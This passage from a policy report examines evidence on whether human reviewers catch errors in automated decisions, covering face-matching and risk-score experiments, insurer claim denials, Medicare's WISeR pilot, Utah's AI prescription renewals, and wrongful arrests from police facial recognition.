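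People can miss a system's errors even when they are easy to spot. In *Simulated AFRS as decision-aids in face matching*, Carragher and Hancock (2022) made a system fail only on pairs that more than 89 percent of people judge correctly by themselves. Participants still often failed to correct these errors, and they overruled many of the system's correct decisions.

Kokje, Lermer and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the influence of design-related factors on human–AI teaming*, reviewed earlier experiments of this kind and found none in which people assisted by AI were, on average, more accurate than the AI. In their own first experiment, however, 30 of the 94 participants were more accurate without the AI's help than the AI was. Each judged only 48 pairs unaided, so some were probably lucky.

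### Combining separate judgments

People and software do better together when neither sees the other's answer. In 2018 NIST, the US standards agency, published a study led by its researcher P. Jonathon Phillips that tested 184 people on 20 difficult pairs of faces. The participants included 57 forensic face examiners, who had months to study the images. The researchers also ran the pairs through several algorithms and averaged each person's rating with the software's similarity score. When they combined one examiner's ratings with the best algorithm's scores, the median result was perfect.

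Phillips, Jeckeln and colleagues (2025), in *Unlocking the power of partnership*, later examined who benefits from averaging their ratings with the software's. They measured accuracy as the chance of rating two randomly chosen images of the same person as more alike than two randomly chosen images of different people. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect judgment scores 1. On a test with 84 pairs and 73 people, the software scored 0.947. Averaging generally helped if the person scored no more than 0.092 below the software. Someone who scored 0.86 alone could still improve the result, because their mistakes partly differed from the software's.

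Pairing the software with people who were much worse at the task usually gave worse results than the software alone. When the researchers paired everyone with the software, about a quarter of the pairs did worse than it did alone. On the 2018 test, the pairs averaged 0.944, slightly below the software's own 0.958. Pairing only people who were close enough to the software in ability, and using the software's answer for the rest, raised the average to 0.975. That last figure is somewhat inflated because the researchers chose the cutoff using the same results they used to evaluate it.

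This is evidence for consulting skilled people, but not for the usual kind of review. Averaging gives the person a fixed influence on the result, while a reviewer either overrules the software or accepts its answer. The algorithms in both tests are also several years old, and as software approaches a perfect score, fewer people may be accurate enough to improve its results.

### Risk scores

A risk score predicts what someone will do, such as whether a defendant will miss court or commit a crime if a judge releases them before trial. Researchers can check the prediction only if the judge releases the defendant.

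Ben Green, who surveyed the 41 oversight policies, and the computer scientist Yiling Chen tested whether people can use such scores well. In *Disparate Interactions* (2019), online workers read short profiles of real defendants and estimated their risk, some with the help of a statistical model's prediction. Those who saw the prediction were still less accurate than the model, and they could not judge the model's accuracy or their own. They also responded to the prediction differently depending on the defendant's race, which led to higher estimates for Black defendants and lower ones for white defendants. The way people use a score can therefore widen a racial gap, in addition to any bias in the score itself.

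In *The Principles and Limits of Algorithm-in-the-Loop Decision Making* (2019), Green and Chen added loan applications and tried several ways of presenting the prediction. Some of these improved people's accuracy, but none led participants to rely on the model more when it performed well and less when it performed badly, and the bias in how they used it persisted.

A trial in a real court produced different results. *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2023), by Kosuke Imai and colleagues, analyzed nearly 1,900 cases in Dane County, Wisconsin. The trial randomized whether the judge received the Public Safety Assessment, a score based on a defendant's age, current charge and record. Receiving the score had little overall effect on the judge's decisions, on what defendants did afterward or on existing racial disparities. There were hints, though, that it made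 decisions harsher for men rated as risky and more lenient for women.

Ben-Michael and colleagues applied their method for comparing people and AI to the same trial. The score did not make the judge's decisions about cash bail significantly more accurate, and following the score alone would have been less accurate than leaving the judge to decide. Green and Chen's online workers, by contrast, did worse than their model. One plausible reason for the difference is that the judge had more information. A judge hears from the lawyers and sees the defendant, while the score uses only nine facts and the online workers had a short profile. The result comes from one county and a simple scoring system, so it may not hold for a more capable model.

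In *Putting a Human in the Loop*, Daniela Sele and Marina Chugunova (2024) tested whether the power to intervene improves decisions. They asked 292 people to choose between predictions from an algorithm and from an equally accurate person. Some participants had to accept the prediction they received, while others could monitor and adjust it. Being able to adjust it made people 7 percentage points more likely to choose the algorithm, but the final decisions were less accurate, and people were less likely to intervene when the algorithm's recommendation was furthest from the truth. These results support Green's worry that human oversight can give false assurance.

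For *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (2025), the European Commission's Joint Research Centre had about 1,400 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany make hiring or lending decisions with advice from an AI. They followed a discriminatory AI as readily as one designed to be fair, so their oversight did not prevent discrimination. Decisions made with the fair AI showed less gender bias, although the professionals' own prejudices still affected their choices. In interviews, participants said they put their company's interests ahead of fairness.

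### Content moderation

Platforms make too many decisions for a person to check each one, so some researchers have tested other ways of involving people. In *Human-AI Collaboration via Conditional Delegation* (2022), Vivian Lai and colleagues asked participants to write rules that defined where a model could be trusted to act alone. For example, a rule might let the model remove a comment it classifies as toxic only if the comment also contains a particular insult. The rules improved the model's performance. One rule can cover thousands of comments, so people supervise the system without reviewing each comment.

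The roles can also be reversed, with AI checking what people write. Community Notes lets users of the social network X attach corrections or context to misleading posts. *AI Feedback Enhances Community-Based Content Moderation through Engagement with Counterarguments* (2025) describes an experiment in which people wrote such notes, received AI feedback and revised them. A separate group of 1,354 people rated the original and revised versions. The results suggest that people can improve a note by engaging with an AI's objections to it.

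X has since tried the opposite arrangement, in which AI drafts notes and people suggest changes. *How Human Feedback Shapes AI-generated Community Notes* (2026) analyzed all 19,146 of these notes. The suggestions improved the notes, and the system adopted factual corrections and additional context more often than subjective judgments about policy. Yet X displayed these notes less often than notes written entirely by people or entirely by AI, largely because too few people took part. The joint notes mostly dealt with posts that nobody else had written about, so the comparison is not a fair test of quality. Still, the low participation suggests that a platform cannot count on volunteers to do the reviewing.

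None of these studies measured how often trained moderators correct wrongful removals, or how often they restore posts that should have stayed down. The studies therefore provide little evidence on whether human review on appeal, which many people read the Digital Services Act as requiring, makes moderation more accurate.

### From the experiment to the job

The experiments differ in who took part and in how close the task was to real work.

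| Experiment | Participants | Right answer | Main difference from real work |
|---|---|---|---|
| White and colleagues, 2015 | Passport staff and untrained people | Known | The applicant was on half the lists |
| Howard and colleagues | Paid volunteers | Known | Labels were wrong half the time |
| Hua and colleagues | Online participants | Known | Photos vanished before the verdict |
| Green and Chen | Online workers | Known from court records | No defendant was affected |
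| Imai and colleagues | A judge | Partly unknown | None, but only one county |
| Lai and colleagues | Online workers | Other people's ratings | Participants wrote rules and decided no appeals |

Results from online workers may exaggerate automation bias. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) reports that five of the studies in which it found this bias used workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, who had no stake in the task and earn more by working fast. Experts doing tasks from their own jobs showed much weaker bias, or none. This is a good reason to doubt that Green and Chen's results apply to judges. There is less reason to discount the bias in hiring and lending, where the Joint Research Centre's participants were professionals and still followed discriminatory advice.

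In face matching, ordinary passport staff did no better than students, so the poor results of untrained volunteers may indicate how well officers would do in a police department that assigns the job to anyone available. Those results are a poor guide to the work of trained laboratory examiners who can spend weeks on a case. White and colleagues did not show the passport staff a verdict on any single candidate, so their results do not show whether professionals are better than volunteers at resisting a wrong match.

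Police investigators could do better or worse than the reviewers in the experiment. They can look for scars and tattoos, ask a colleague and take more than a few seconds. But Edakoth and colleagues used sharp, evenly lit photographs of people facing the camera, and police often start with a blurred still from a security video. The pairs in the experiment also came from only about 2,000 people. A police database may hold millions, so the software can find much closer lookalikes.

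## Human review in deployed health systems

Unlike in an experiment, where researchers set the conditions, reviewers in a working system have an employer who decides how long they get and what they see, and who may gain or lose money from their decisions. American health insurers are the best-documented example because journalists and lawyers have obtained some of their internal records.

### Cigna's batch denials

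For more than a decade, the insurer Cigna has used a system called PXDX, short for procedure-to-diagnosis, to check claims for tests and treatments that patients have already received. Most cost a few hundred dollars. ProPublica and The Capitol Forum described how the system works in a 2023 investigation based on internal documents and interviews with former employees.

Cigna's software checks each claim against a list of the procedures that the company accepts for each diagnosis. If the procedure is on the list for the patient's diagnosis, Cigna pays automatically. If it is not, the software marks the claim for denial and sends it to a medical director, a doctor whom Cigna employs to review claims. The medical director signs denials electronically in batches, without opening the patients' files. Each patient then gets a letter, signed by the doctor, which states that the treatment was not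 medically necessary. One former Cigna doctor said it took about 10 seconds to submit 50 denials.

Over two months in 2022, Cigna's doctors denied more than 300,000 claims in this way, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, or about 100 hours in total. At five minutes per claim, the reviews would have taken 25,000 hours, the full-time work of about 75 doctors over those two months. One medical director denied 121,000 claims in the first two months of that year, which would have taken her about five years at five minutes each.

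Careful review would have made many of these denials unprofitable. In an ordinary denial, a nurse screens the claim before a medical director reviews it. Former executives said this process could cost a few hundred dollars, so Cigna had found it cheaper to pay small claims than to examine them. In 2014 the company considered adding a test for nerve damage to the list, expecting to deny 17,800 more claims a year and save about $2.4 million, or $135 per claim. If each denial had needed an ordinary review, Cigna would probably have lost money. The cost of a doctor's time had protected these patients from denials, whether or not the doctor would have noticed any mistakes, but it had also led Cigna to pay for some tests it considered unnecessary.

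The documents do not show how many of the denials were wrong. In one case, Cigna wrongly denied payment for a $350 blood test that confirmed a vitamin D deficiency in Nick van Terheyden, a physician in Maryland. He appealed, and a second Cigna doctor upheld the denial because his records showed no earlier deficiency, although one would be hard to document without a test. Seven months after the test, an outside doctor read his medical record and found the test justified, and Cigna paid. Cigna estimated that only 5 percent of patients would appeal a PXDX denial, which would be about 15,000 of the 300,000.

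Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete". It said that PXDX speeds up payment for routine screenings and denied that its doctors could reject claims without examining them, but it declined to give details. It also pointed out that the system does not deny anyone care, because the patient has already been treated. PXDX is a fixed matching list, not a model that learns from data, so the case is better evidence of how an employer can organize review than of how accurate AI is.

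Policyholders sued Cigna over PXDX in federal court in California (*Kisting-Leung v. Cigna*). In March 2025 the court dismissed some of their claims and let others proceed. At that stage, the court had to assume that the facts they alleged were true.

### UnitedHealth and nH Predict

The estate of Gene Lokken sued UnitedHealth over coverage decisions made while patients were still receiving care. The company's subsidiary naviHealth uses software called nH Predict to estimate how long a patient will need care in a skilled nursing facility after leaving the hospital. The plaintiffs allege that UnitedHealth cut off coverage based on these estimates instead of doctors' judgment.

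The plaintiffs' remaining legal claims rest on UnitedHealth's promises to its members, not on a law about AI. The company's coverage documents said that "clinical services staff" and "physicians" would decide insurance claims. According to the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (2026), the question is whether UnitedHealth kept that promise. An insurer that tells its customers a doctor will decide may therefore have to prove that one did, even where no statute requires a doctor to decide.

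UnitedHealth says that it does not use nH Predict to make coverage decisions and that the case therefore starts from a "faulty premise". The parties' *Joint Status Report* (2025) also lists the legal defenses the company has reserved: that federal Medicare law overrides the claims, that the plaintiffs did not complete the required appeals, and that they sued the wrong party. The court has not yet decided what part the software played.

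In March 2026 the court ordered UnitedHealth to hand over documents that may help answer that question. They include records on whether the company designed nH Predict to replace doctors' decisions, what its internal AI review board concluded, and how it evaluated, paid and disciplined the care coordinators and medical directors who made recommendations. UnitedHealth must also identify the employees involved in issuing notices that coverage would end, a group it says numbers in the thousands. It does not have to disclose the software's data, rules or source code, so the plaintiffs may learn more about the pressure on reviewers than about how often the model was wrong.

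The order also cites a 2024 Senate investigation, which found that UnitedHealth's denial rate for care after a hospital stay more than doubled after it began using naviHealth and nH Predict in 2019. The timing fits the plaintiffs' account, but UnitedHealth started using the new contractor and the new software at the same time, so the increase alone cannot show which caused it or whether a doctor examined the denials.

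A trial is at least a year away. *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (Elkins, 2026) gives the plaintiffs until December 31, 2026 to ask the court to let them represent all affected members, and requires the case to be ready for trial by about December 6, 2027. In August 2026 the two sides were still arguing over whether UnitedHealth could add another defense. One of the plaintiffs' proposed measures of damages is how much members overpaid for their insurance, given the alleged misconduct (*Plaintiffs Response to Motion to Amend*, 2026).

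### How often insurers reverse their denials

The 90 percent error rate alleged in the UnitedHealth complaint is based on appeals. The plaintiffs say patients who contested these denials won more than nine times out of ten. Official figures for similar decisions are about as high. HHS OIG's *Medicare Advantage Organizations Overturned Nearly All Appealed Prior Authorization Denials* (2026) examined requests for admission to skilled nursing facilities at 19 Medicare Advantage insurers in June 2024. The insurers reversed 95 percent of the denials that patients or their doctors appealed. NaviHealth handled half of all the requests, including some for insurers other than UnitedHealth, and 97 percent of its appealed denials were overturned.

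| Prior authorization decisions in Medicare Advantage | Requests denied | Denials appealed | Appealed denials reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| All services, 2024 | 7.7% | 11.5% | 80.7% |
| Skilled nursing facilities, June 2024 | 12% | 18% | 95% |
| Standard requests to the largest insurers, 2025 | 12% | Not reported | 67% |

The first row comes from *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026) and the last from *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain* (2026), both by KFF, a health policy research group. The 2025 figure leaves out urgent requests and smaller insurers, and KFF weighted it by each insurer's enrollment, so the lower figure does not mean that insurers improved.

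These reversal rates cannot be applied to denials that nobody appealed, which made up 82 percent of denials in the skilled nursing data. Insurers reversed 95 percent of the 18 percent that were appealed, or about 17 percent of all denials.

A reversal also does not always mean that the first reviewer made a mistake. Sometimes the original request lacked documents that the doctor supplied later. In other cases, the insurer may have a tactical reason to give in. If a Medicare Advantage plan upholds its own denial, the case goes automatically to an independent reviewer. KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Deny Prior Authorization Requests for Post-Acute Care* suggests that plans may prefer to reverse a denial because losing at that stage hurts their Medicare quality rating. Where there is no automatic outside review, insurers reversed fewer appealed denials in 2025, only 47 percent in Medicaid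 and 43 percent in federal marketplace plans.

This incentive probably does not explain the whole 95 percent. The same insurers, under the same rules, reversed only 36 percent of appealed denials for long-term care hospitals, according to HHS OIG's *The Three Largest Medicare Advantage Organizations Denied Requests for Long-Term Acute Care*. That care is more expensive, so insurers have more reason to defend those denials, but the gap is large enough to suggest that something was wrong with the first decisions on nursing facilities. The inspector general concluded that insurers had initially refused some patients care they needed, and found that insurers denied 40 percent of requests from people already living in nursing homes, compared with 11 percent of requests from everyone else.

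Insurers' groups dispute these findings. In comments reported by MedCity News (2026), the Better Medicare Alliance said that the 2024 data were out of date because health plans had since stopped requiring about 6.5 million prior authorizations. AHIP, which represents insurers, said that the inspector general had ignored wide differences in the cost and quality of nursing facilities. Those differences could justify some refusals, but they do not explain why insurers withdrew nearly all the refusals that patients challenged.

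None of these figures separates decisions that involved AI from those that did not. They are still relevant because the federal rule requiring professional review before a denial was already in force. Unless insurers ignored the rule, most of these denials had been reviewed beforehand. The rule evidently did not prevent a large number of denials that the insurers themselves later abandoned.

### Medicare's WISeR pilot

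Traditional Medicare, which the federal government runs directly, has seldom required prior authorization. In January 2026, the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS) started a six-year pilot that expands prior authorization in Arizona, New Jersey, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas and Washington. The pilot, called the Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction (WISeR) Model, covers 13 services that CMS considers prone to fraud or overuse, such as steroid injections for back pain and skin substitutes for chronic wounds. Private technology companies review the requests with the help of AI.

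A doctor's office sends the patient's records to the company assigned to its state. If the software finds that the request meets Medicare's existing criteria, the company can approve it immediately. If not, one of the company's licensed clinicians has to review the request before the company can refuse it. CMS's *WISeR Model Frequently Asked Questions* says most answers will come within 72 hours. After a refusal, the doctor can resubmit the request as often as they like and ask to discuss it with a clinician. Doctors can also skip prior authorization and treat the patient, but then a clinician reviews the claim before Medicare pays it.

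WISeR therefore follows the same pattern as most of the state insurance laws, with automatic approvals and human review of denials, but the way it pays companies is unusual. Under CMS's *WISeR Model Payment Methodology*, a company gets a share of the estimated savings when it refuses a request that does not meet the criteria. It earns nothing for an approval or for a refusal that is later reversed. However, a wrong refusal that nobody challenges earns the company as much as a correct one unless an audit finds the mistake.

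CMS argues that other parts of the design remove the temptation. A company gets only one payment per patient for each service and must cover the cost of every resubmission, so a careless refusal can be expensive. CMS also audits decisions, lowers payments for inaccurate or late ones, and can expel a company from the pilot. However, a poor quality score appears to reduce payments by only 5 to 10 percent. *New Records Reveal Problems with Medicare’s AI Prior Authorization Experiment* (Cohen, 2026) describes the records that indicate this, about 1,000 pages that the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, obtained by suing CMS.

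The threat of losing payments on appeal may not be strong either. In 2022, before WISeR, patients and doctors appealed 6.4 percent of denied prior authorization requests in traditional Medicare, and 28.7 percent of those appeals succeeded, according to KFF. At those rates, a WISeR company would lose its payment on fewer than 2 percent of its refusals through appeals. Free resubmissions may be a stronger check if doctors have the staff to keep trying.

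The records show many delays, including one request that, according to EFF, went unanswered for 83 days. *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings as Patients Fear* (Hanson, 2026) describes letters in which CMS confronted four of the six companies between January and March.

| Company and state | Problem raised by CMS | Company's reply |
|---|---|---|
| Genzeon, New Jersey | 459 cases awaiting a decision letter, some for 23 days | Took "full responsibility" and said it had fixed most causes |
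| Zyter, Arizona | No decision letters sent to doctors or patients | Blamed technical problems and a late start |
| Virtix Health, Washington | Blank or incomplete letters and questionable patterns of denial | None in the released records |
| Innovaccer, Ohio | Online portal still closed after an extended deadline | None in the released records |

*New Medicare Scheme Uses AI and New Prior Authorization Requirement*, a report critical of the program from the Office of Senator Maria Cantwell, cites an April survey of 16 hospitals in Washington, which found that procedures patients used to complete in about two weeks were taking four to eight. Michael Edgerly, a 78-year-old retired mailman with severe back pain, waited more than seven weeks for an injection. The company denied it, then approved it after his doctor appealed.

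The delays resulted from the program as a whole, including its new requirement for prior approval, and no published data separate the part due to human review. Some of the trouble came from a rushed launch, and Innovaccer told CMS that it would approve every request automatically until its software was ready. Late letters and broken portals therefore do not show that the clinicians reviewed requests slowly.

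In WISeR's first three months, two companies refused more than 20,000 requests, and Virtix refused more than it approved. Traditional Medicare's older prior authorization programs denied 22.9 percent of requests in 2024. CMS chose the WISeR services because it suspected overuse, so a higher denial rate could mean that the program is working as intended. To find out, someone would have to check a random sample of the refusals against Medicare's criteria. CMS says it carries out audits, but it had released no comprehensive data by June, according to a letter from members of Congress (Office of Representative DelBene, 2026).

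Individual cases suggest that some clinicians are not reading the files closely. A radiologist in Oklahoma told KFF Health News, for its article *Medicare's AI Push Snarls Patients and Doctors in Errors and Delays*, that he had recorded four times that a patient had no numbness, yet the reviewer refused spinal surgery because of numbness. An Arizona doctor requested an injection in a patient's neck and received a refusal about the middle of the back. Doctors suspect that AI made these mistakes. The head of Humata Health, the company assigned to Oklahoma, said he had not heard of any such AI errors. If the doctors' accounts are accurate, a clinician approved each refusal without catching a mistake that could have been found by comparing it with the request, whether or not AI made the mistake.

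CMS defends the pilot as a way to protect patients and taxpayers. Medicare's spending on skin substitutes rose by almost 700 percent in two years, and unnecessary procedures can injure people. Abe Sutton, who directs the CMS center running the pilot, said the pilot aims to reduce inappropriate care "without delaying appropriate care". He accepted that only a small percentage of doctors commit fraud or waste money.

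The program's future is uncertain. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, concluded in May that CMS had effectively transferred some Medicare payment decisions to the companies and should have sent the plan to Congress first. In July the Senate voted along party lines to defeat an attempt to repeal the pilot (Olsen, 2026, *Senate Republicans kill bid to end Medicare prior authorization pilot*). The temporary law that funds the pilot expires on December 11, and a House committee has approved a bill that would cut off the pilot's funding.

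### Utah's plan to phase out prior review

CMS requires a clinician to review each WISeR denial, but Utah is preparing to let software renew prescriptions, a decision that normally needs a doctor. In January 2026 the company Doctronic began a pilot in which its AI handles renewal requests. The state's AI office temporarily relaxed the rules that would otherwise have prevented the pilot. The AI may renew 191 common drugs for 30, 60 or 90 days if a licensed provider has already prescribed them. It may not start a new drug, change a treatment plan or renew controlled substances.

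The plan reduces review in stages. In the first phase, a licensed practitioner must authorize every renewal. In the second, Doctronic will check 10 percent of cases, and in the third, a random sample, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*. Most patients in Utah would eventually receive a renewal that no doctor had seen, whereas the Swedish mammography trial kept a radiologist on every scan.

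In May the state published data on the first five months, which TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* summarized. The AI recommended renewal in 72 percent of cases and passed the other 28 percent to a physician, for example because the patient needed new lab work. Reviewing physicians agreed with 91 percent of the recommended renewals. In the other 9 percent they wanted more information, and a second physician reviewed the case. Some accounts give an agreement rate of 97 percent, which includes renewals that either of the two physicians accepted. The 91 percent rate is the better measure of what one reviewer would have done.

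Out of every 100 requests, the AI recommended renewing 72, and the first physician would have held back about six or seven of those. After the second review, about two remained in doubt. Of the 28 requests the AI did not recommend renewing, physicians thought it had been too cautious in about nine. If the second phase had applied, Doctronic would have checked only about one in 10 of the doubtful renewals. A physician's request for more information does not mean that a renewal was dangerous, and the state's office reports that the disagreements it examined carried at most a minor-to-moderate risk.

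These figures measure agreement, which is weaker evidence than accuracy. The physicians worked for Doctronic and judged each case on the information the AI had gathered. If the AI failed to ask about a new symptom, the physician would usually not know about it either, and both would approve the renewal. The state has started an independent review, which could be more informative if its doctors contact patients or read their full medical records.

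A mistaken approval also matters more here than at an insurer, because a patient who wrongly receives a renewal may keep taking a drug that has become harmful. In April Utah's medical licensing board asked the state to suspend the pilot. The board complained that it had learned of the agreement only after the system was running, and argued that a renewal is a clinical decision that requires reassessing the dose, looking for side effects and checking that the drug still works. The state replied that physicians were still reviewing every recommendation and that the AI could not alter treatment. The state and the board have since set up a joint working group.

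That reply defends the first phase but does not address what happens when the reviews stop. The law professor Michelle Mello, whose commentary TechTarget cites, adds that the contract leaves unclear how far Doctronic would be accountable if an error injured a patient. She also warns that the company could later extend the system with less scrutiny than it received at the start.

The case for reducing review is that many patients run out of medicine because renewing a prescription is inconvenient. Doctronic's co-founder attributes 125,000 preventable deaths a year in the United States to people not taking their medication, and about 30 percent of the problem to difficulty getting prescriptions. Even if those figures are right, nobody has shown that the pilot reduces the harm. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, a status page written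 about three months after the launch, reported no serious safety incidents but no robust evidence of benefits. Outside testers had found weaknesses that someone deliberately misusing the system might exploit, though the office thought ordinary users were unlikely to be harmed.

About seven months after launch, Utah's pilot was still in its first phase, in which a physician had to authorize every renewal, so it had produced no evidence about what happens without prior review. The pilot's order of steps is sensible: first measure how often reviewers disagree with the software, then reduce review if the disagreements prove harmless. Whether Utah can do this safely depends on how many serious mistakes it is prepared to miss. If one renewal in 1,000 were seriously wrong, 10,000 renewals would include about 10 serious errors, and a 10 percent sample would contain about one of them on average.

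### What happens to reviewers' skills

Doctors who work with AI every day may become worse at working without it. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) looked for this effect in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*. They studied four centers in Poland that introduced AI software in late 2021 to help doctors find polyps, growths in the bowel that can turn into cancer. The software marks suspicious areas on the video during the examination. As part of a trial, the centers still performed some colonoscopies without it, depending on the date.

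The researchers compared unaided colonoscopies from the three months before the software arrived with those from the three months after. The share of patients in whom the doctor found at least one adenoma, a type of polyp that can become cancerous, fell from 28.4 percent (226 of 795) to 22.4 percent (145 of 648). This drop of 6 percentage points is unlikely to be due to chance, although the true drop could plausibly be anywhere between about 2 and 10 points. Each of the 19 doctors had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

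One explanation is that the doctors had come to rely on the software to direct their attention and searched less carefully when it was off. The study can't establish this, because it had no comparison group of centers that never adopted the software. The patients in the two periods may also have differed in ways the researchers could not adjust for. The doctors were much busier in the second period, when the centers performed 1,382 colonoscopies, counting those with AI, compared with 795 in the first, so tired or hurried doctors might have missed more polyps anyway. Three months is also a short time to lose a skill built over thousands of examinations, so a change in habits or workload seems at least as likely as a permanent loss of ability.

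If the effect is real, it weakens human review over time. The study did not test whether doctors noticed the software's mistakes, but finding a polyp that the software has missed takes the same skill as finding one without help. In the break-even formula, the share of errors that reviewers correct would shrink the longer they used the system. A hospital that tested its reviewers only when it bought the software could be relying on an outdated result. It could guard against this by continuing to schedule some examinations without AI, as the Polish centers did, and tracking how many polyps each doctor finds.

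## Police use of facial recognition and risk scores: audits and wrongful arrests

Patients get a letter when an insurer refuses a treatment and can appeal, but people arrested after a police face search may never learn that software picked them out, so there is no reversal rate to study. The best evidence on routine practice comes from auditors with access to police files. Lawsuits and news reports describe individual mistakes in more detail, but they cover only those that came to light.

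### The New York audit

On November 17, 2026, the city Department of Investigation's inspector general for the NYPD published a review of the NYPD's facial recognition policy. The NYPD's Intelligence Division carried out about 26,000 analyses in 2025, and about 8,700 of them, or a third, went without the supervisor's check, according to *Biometrics* (2026), an article by CaraComp, which sells face comparison software.

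The supervisor's approval is the last check in the NYPD procedure, so the third of matches that lack it may still have been checked earlier and were not necessarily wrong. Some searches also end without a usable candidate, which leaves a supervisor little to approve. The problem is smaller than it looks if such searches make up most of the 8,700, and larger if supervisors mainly skipped promising matches.

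The inspector general made 17 recommendations and found gaps in training, oversight and record keeping. According to The Chief's *NYPD facial recognition practices face new scrutiny in watchdog report*, the inspector general also concluded that the NYPD largely complies with the POST Act, a 2020 city law. But the law mainly requires the police to publish policies on their surveillance technology, so a department can comply with much of it without following its own procedure. The NYPD said it was reviewing the findings.

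Auditors can easily count missing approvals, but they have a harder time telling whether supervisors compared the faces carefully before approving a match. To judge this, they would need to know how often supervisors rejected a candidate and how often an approved candidate turned out to be the wrong person.

A rule on one police unit's facial recognition searches also offers little protection if officers can ask another agency to run them. The NYPD's own investigators normally search only arrest and parole photographs. In 2025 the news site The City reported that a New York fire marshal had used Clearview AI, which searches photos collected from the internet, to identify a student protester for the police.

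### Live and retrospective searches in Britain

British police use facial recognition in two ways. In a live search, cameras compare passers-by with a watchlist, and officers nearby decide whether to stop anyone the system flags. In a retrospective search, which the NYPD also uses, police start with an image from a past crime.

The UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), made 29 recommendations in an audit of London's Metropolitan Police published in November 2026. The ICO had already audited five other forces. Infosecurity Magazine's *ICO Urges Police to Improve Data Governance in Facial Recognition Rollouts* reports that the ICO found these forces complied with data protection law more often in live searches than in retrospective ones, but wanted significant improvements overall. The compliance rates cover much more than human review.

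The police inspectorate for England and Wales looked more directly at what officers do with a match. Bot Mutiny's *UK Police Inspectors Warn Retrospective Facial Recognition Risks Wrongful Arrests* (2026) summarizes the Guardian's account of the inspectorate's report, which covered only retrospective searches. Some investigators did not know that a match was "intelligence rather than evidence" and that they had to make further enquiries before acting on it. Others knew but did too little to corroborate it. In a small number of cases, officers relied on a match so heavily that they acted inappropriately. Inspectors also warned that the algorithm was more likely to wrongly flag people from ethnic minorities.

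The inspectors did not say how common these failures were, but some should be easy to fix. Any detective can learn that a match is only a lead, even though many people cannot learn to tell two similar strangers apart.

Officers using live cameras have an advantage because they meet the person before deciding whether to make an arrest. They can ask for a name, check identity documents and compare the person's height and build with the record. The Metropolitan Police reported that its cameras scanned more than 3 million faces in the year to September 2025 and produced 10 false alerts, and that officers made 962 arrests. A senior officer quoted by Computer Weekly said the technology had never led to a wrongful arrest in South Wales. These are the forces' own figures, but a false alert is fairly likely to come to light when an officer checks the person's identity.

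Officers may not correct a false match even after meeting the person. In 2024 the Metropolitan Police's system wrongly flagged Shaun Thompson, a volunteer who works to reduce knife crime, near London Bridge. He showed officers several identity documents, but they kept him for almost half an hour and threatened to arrest him. Thompson and the director of Big Brother Watch, a civil liberties group, challenged the force's policy in court and lost. According to the Metropolitan Police's *Met wins judicial review over use of Live Facial Recognition*, the court found that the policy complies with human rights law and has clear and effective safeguards. A court can uphold a policy's safeguards even though officers applied them poorly in one case.

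### Three arrests

In February 2025 a woman in Manhattan reported that a delivery man had exposed himself to her. According to The New York Times, police ran a grainy still from security video through their facial recognition software, which returned six candidates, all Black men with dreadlocks and facial hair. An examiner chose Trevis Williams, whose photo was on file from an earlier arrest. The examiner's report included a warning that the match was not probable cause. A detective then put Williams's picture in a photo lineup, and the woman picked him out. Police arrested him in April.

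Police were looking for a man about 5 feet 6 inches tall, but Williams is 6 feet 2. He spent two days in jail. His lawyer, Diane Akerman of the Legal Aid Society, says prosecutors continued the case after the defense told them he had been nowhere near the scene. According to Particle.news' *City Watchdog Urged to Probe NYPD Facial Recognition After Wrongful Arrest*, phone data indicated that he was elsewhere, and the case ended in July.

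Noticing the eight-inch difference in height required no skill at comparing faces. But the examiner's task was to compare two photographs, and the detective had a witness who agreed with the match. Because the department does not define corroboration, the detective could treat the lineup as sufficient corroboration without checking Williams's height or where he had been.

Robert Dillon's case involved several agencies. Police in Jacksonville Beach, Florida, were looking for a man who had tried to lure a child at a fast-food restaurant. The American Civil Liberties Union of Florida says the police had a grainy image of the suspect run through a face search program, which listed Dillon as a possible match. He lived in Fort Myers, more than 300 miles away, and says he had never been to Jacksonville Beach. Police arrested him in August 2024.

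ACLU's *First Amended Complaint* (2026), which gives Dillon's side, alleges that investigators treated a possible match as nearly certain, showed a witness his photo in an array tainted by the false match, and omitted evidence in his favor from their warrant application. Action News Jax, a local television station, reported that the software had rated him a 93 percent match. That score measures how similar two photos are, not the chance that they show the same person.

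Dillon is suing the Jacksonville Beach police, two county sheriff's offices and two officers. When one agency runs the software and another makes the arrest, each may assume the other has checked the match.

In the third case, the human check was an officer looking at the same images. The Guardian reported in February 2026 that Thames Valley Police had arrested Alvi Choudhury, a software engineer, at his home in Southampton on suspicion of a burglary in Milton Keynes, about 100 miles away. He said he had never been to Milton Keynes, and he thought the man in the video looked about 10 years younger than him. The force held him for almost 10 hours. It defended the arrest by saying the investigating officer had made their own visual assessment after the software produced the match.

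If that account is right, an officer reviewed the software's output and could have rejected it. The review failed because the officer already knew the software's answer and added no new information. Phoning to find out where Choudhury had been that day might have been more useful than looking at his face again.

### How a match taints a photo lineup

A photo lineup mixes the suspect's picture with pictures of people known to be innocent, called fillers. It works best when police suspect someone for a reason unrelated to appearance. If a tip led police to an innocent man, he probably resembles the culprit no more than the fillers do. A witness who guesses will then usually pick a filler, and police will know the witness is unreliable.

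A face search removes much of this protection. The software picks the suspect from a large database because he looks like the culprit, whereas police usually choose fillers to fit a general description. If the match is wrong, the innocent suspect may still look more like the culprit than anyone else in the lineup, so even a witness with a good memory could pick him.

The table uses invented figures to show how much this can matter. In this example, the evidence before the lineup gives a 50 percent chance that the suspect is guilty, and the witness picks a guilty suspect 60 percent of the time.

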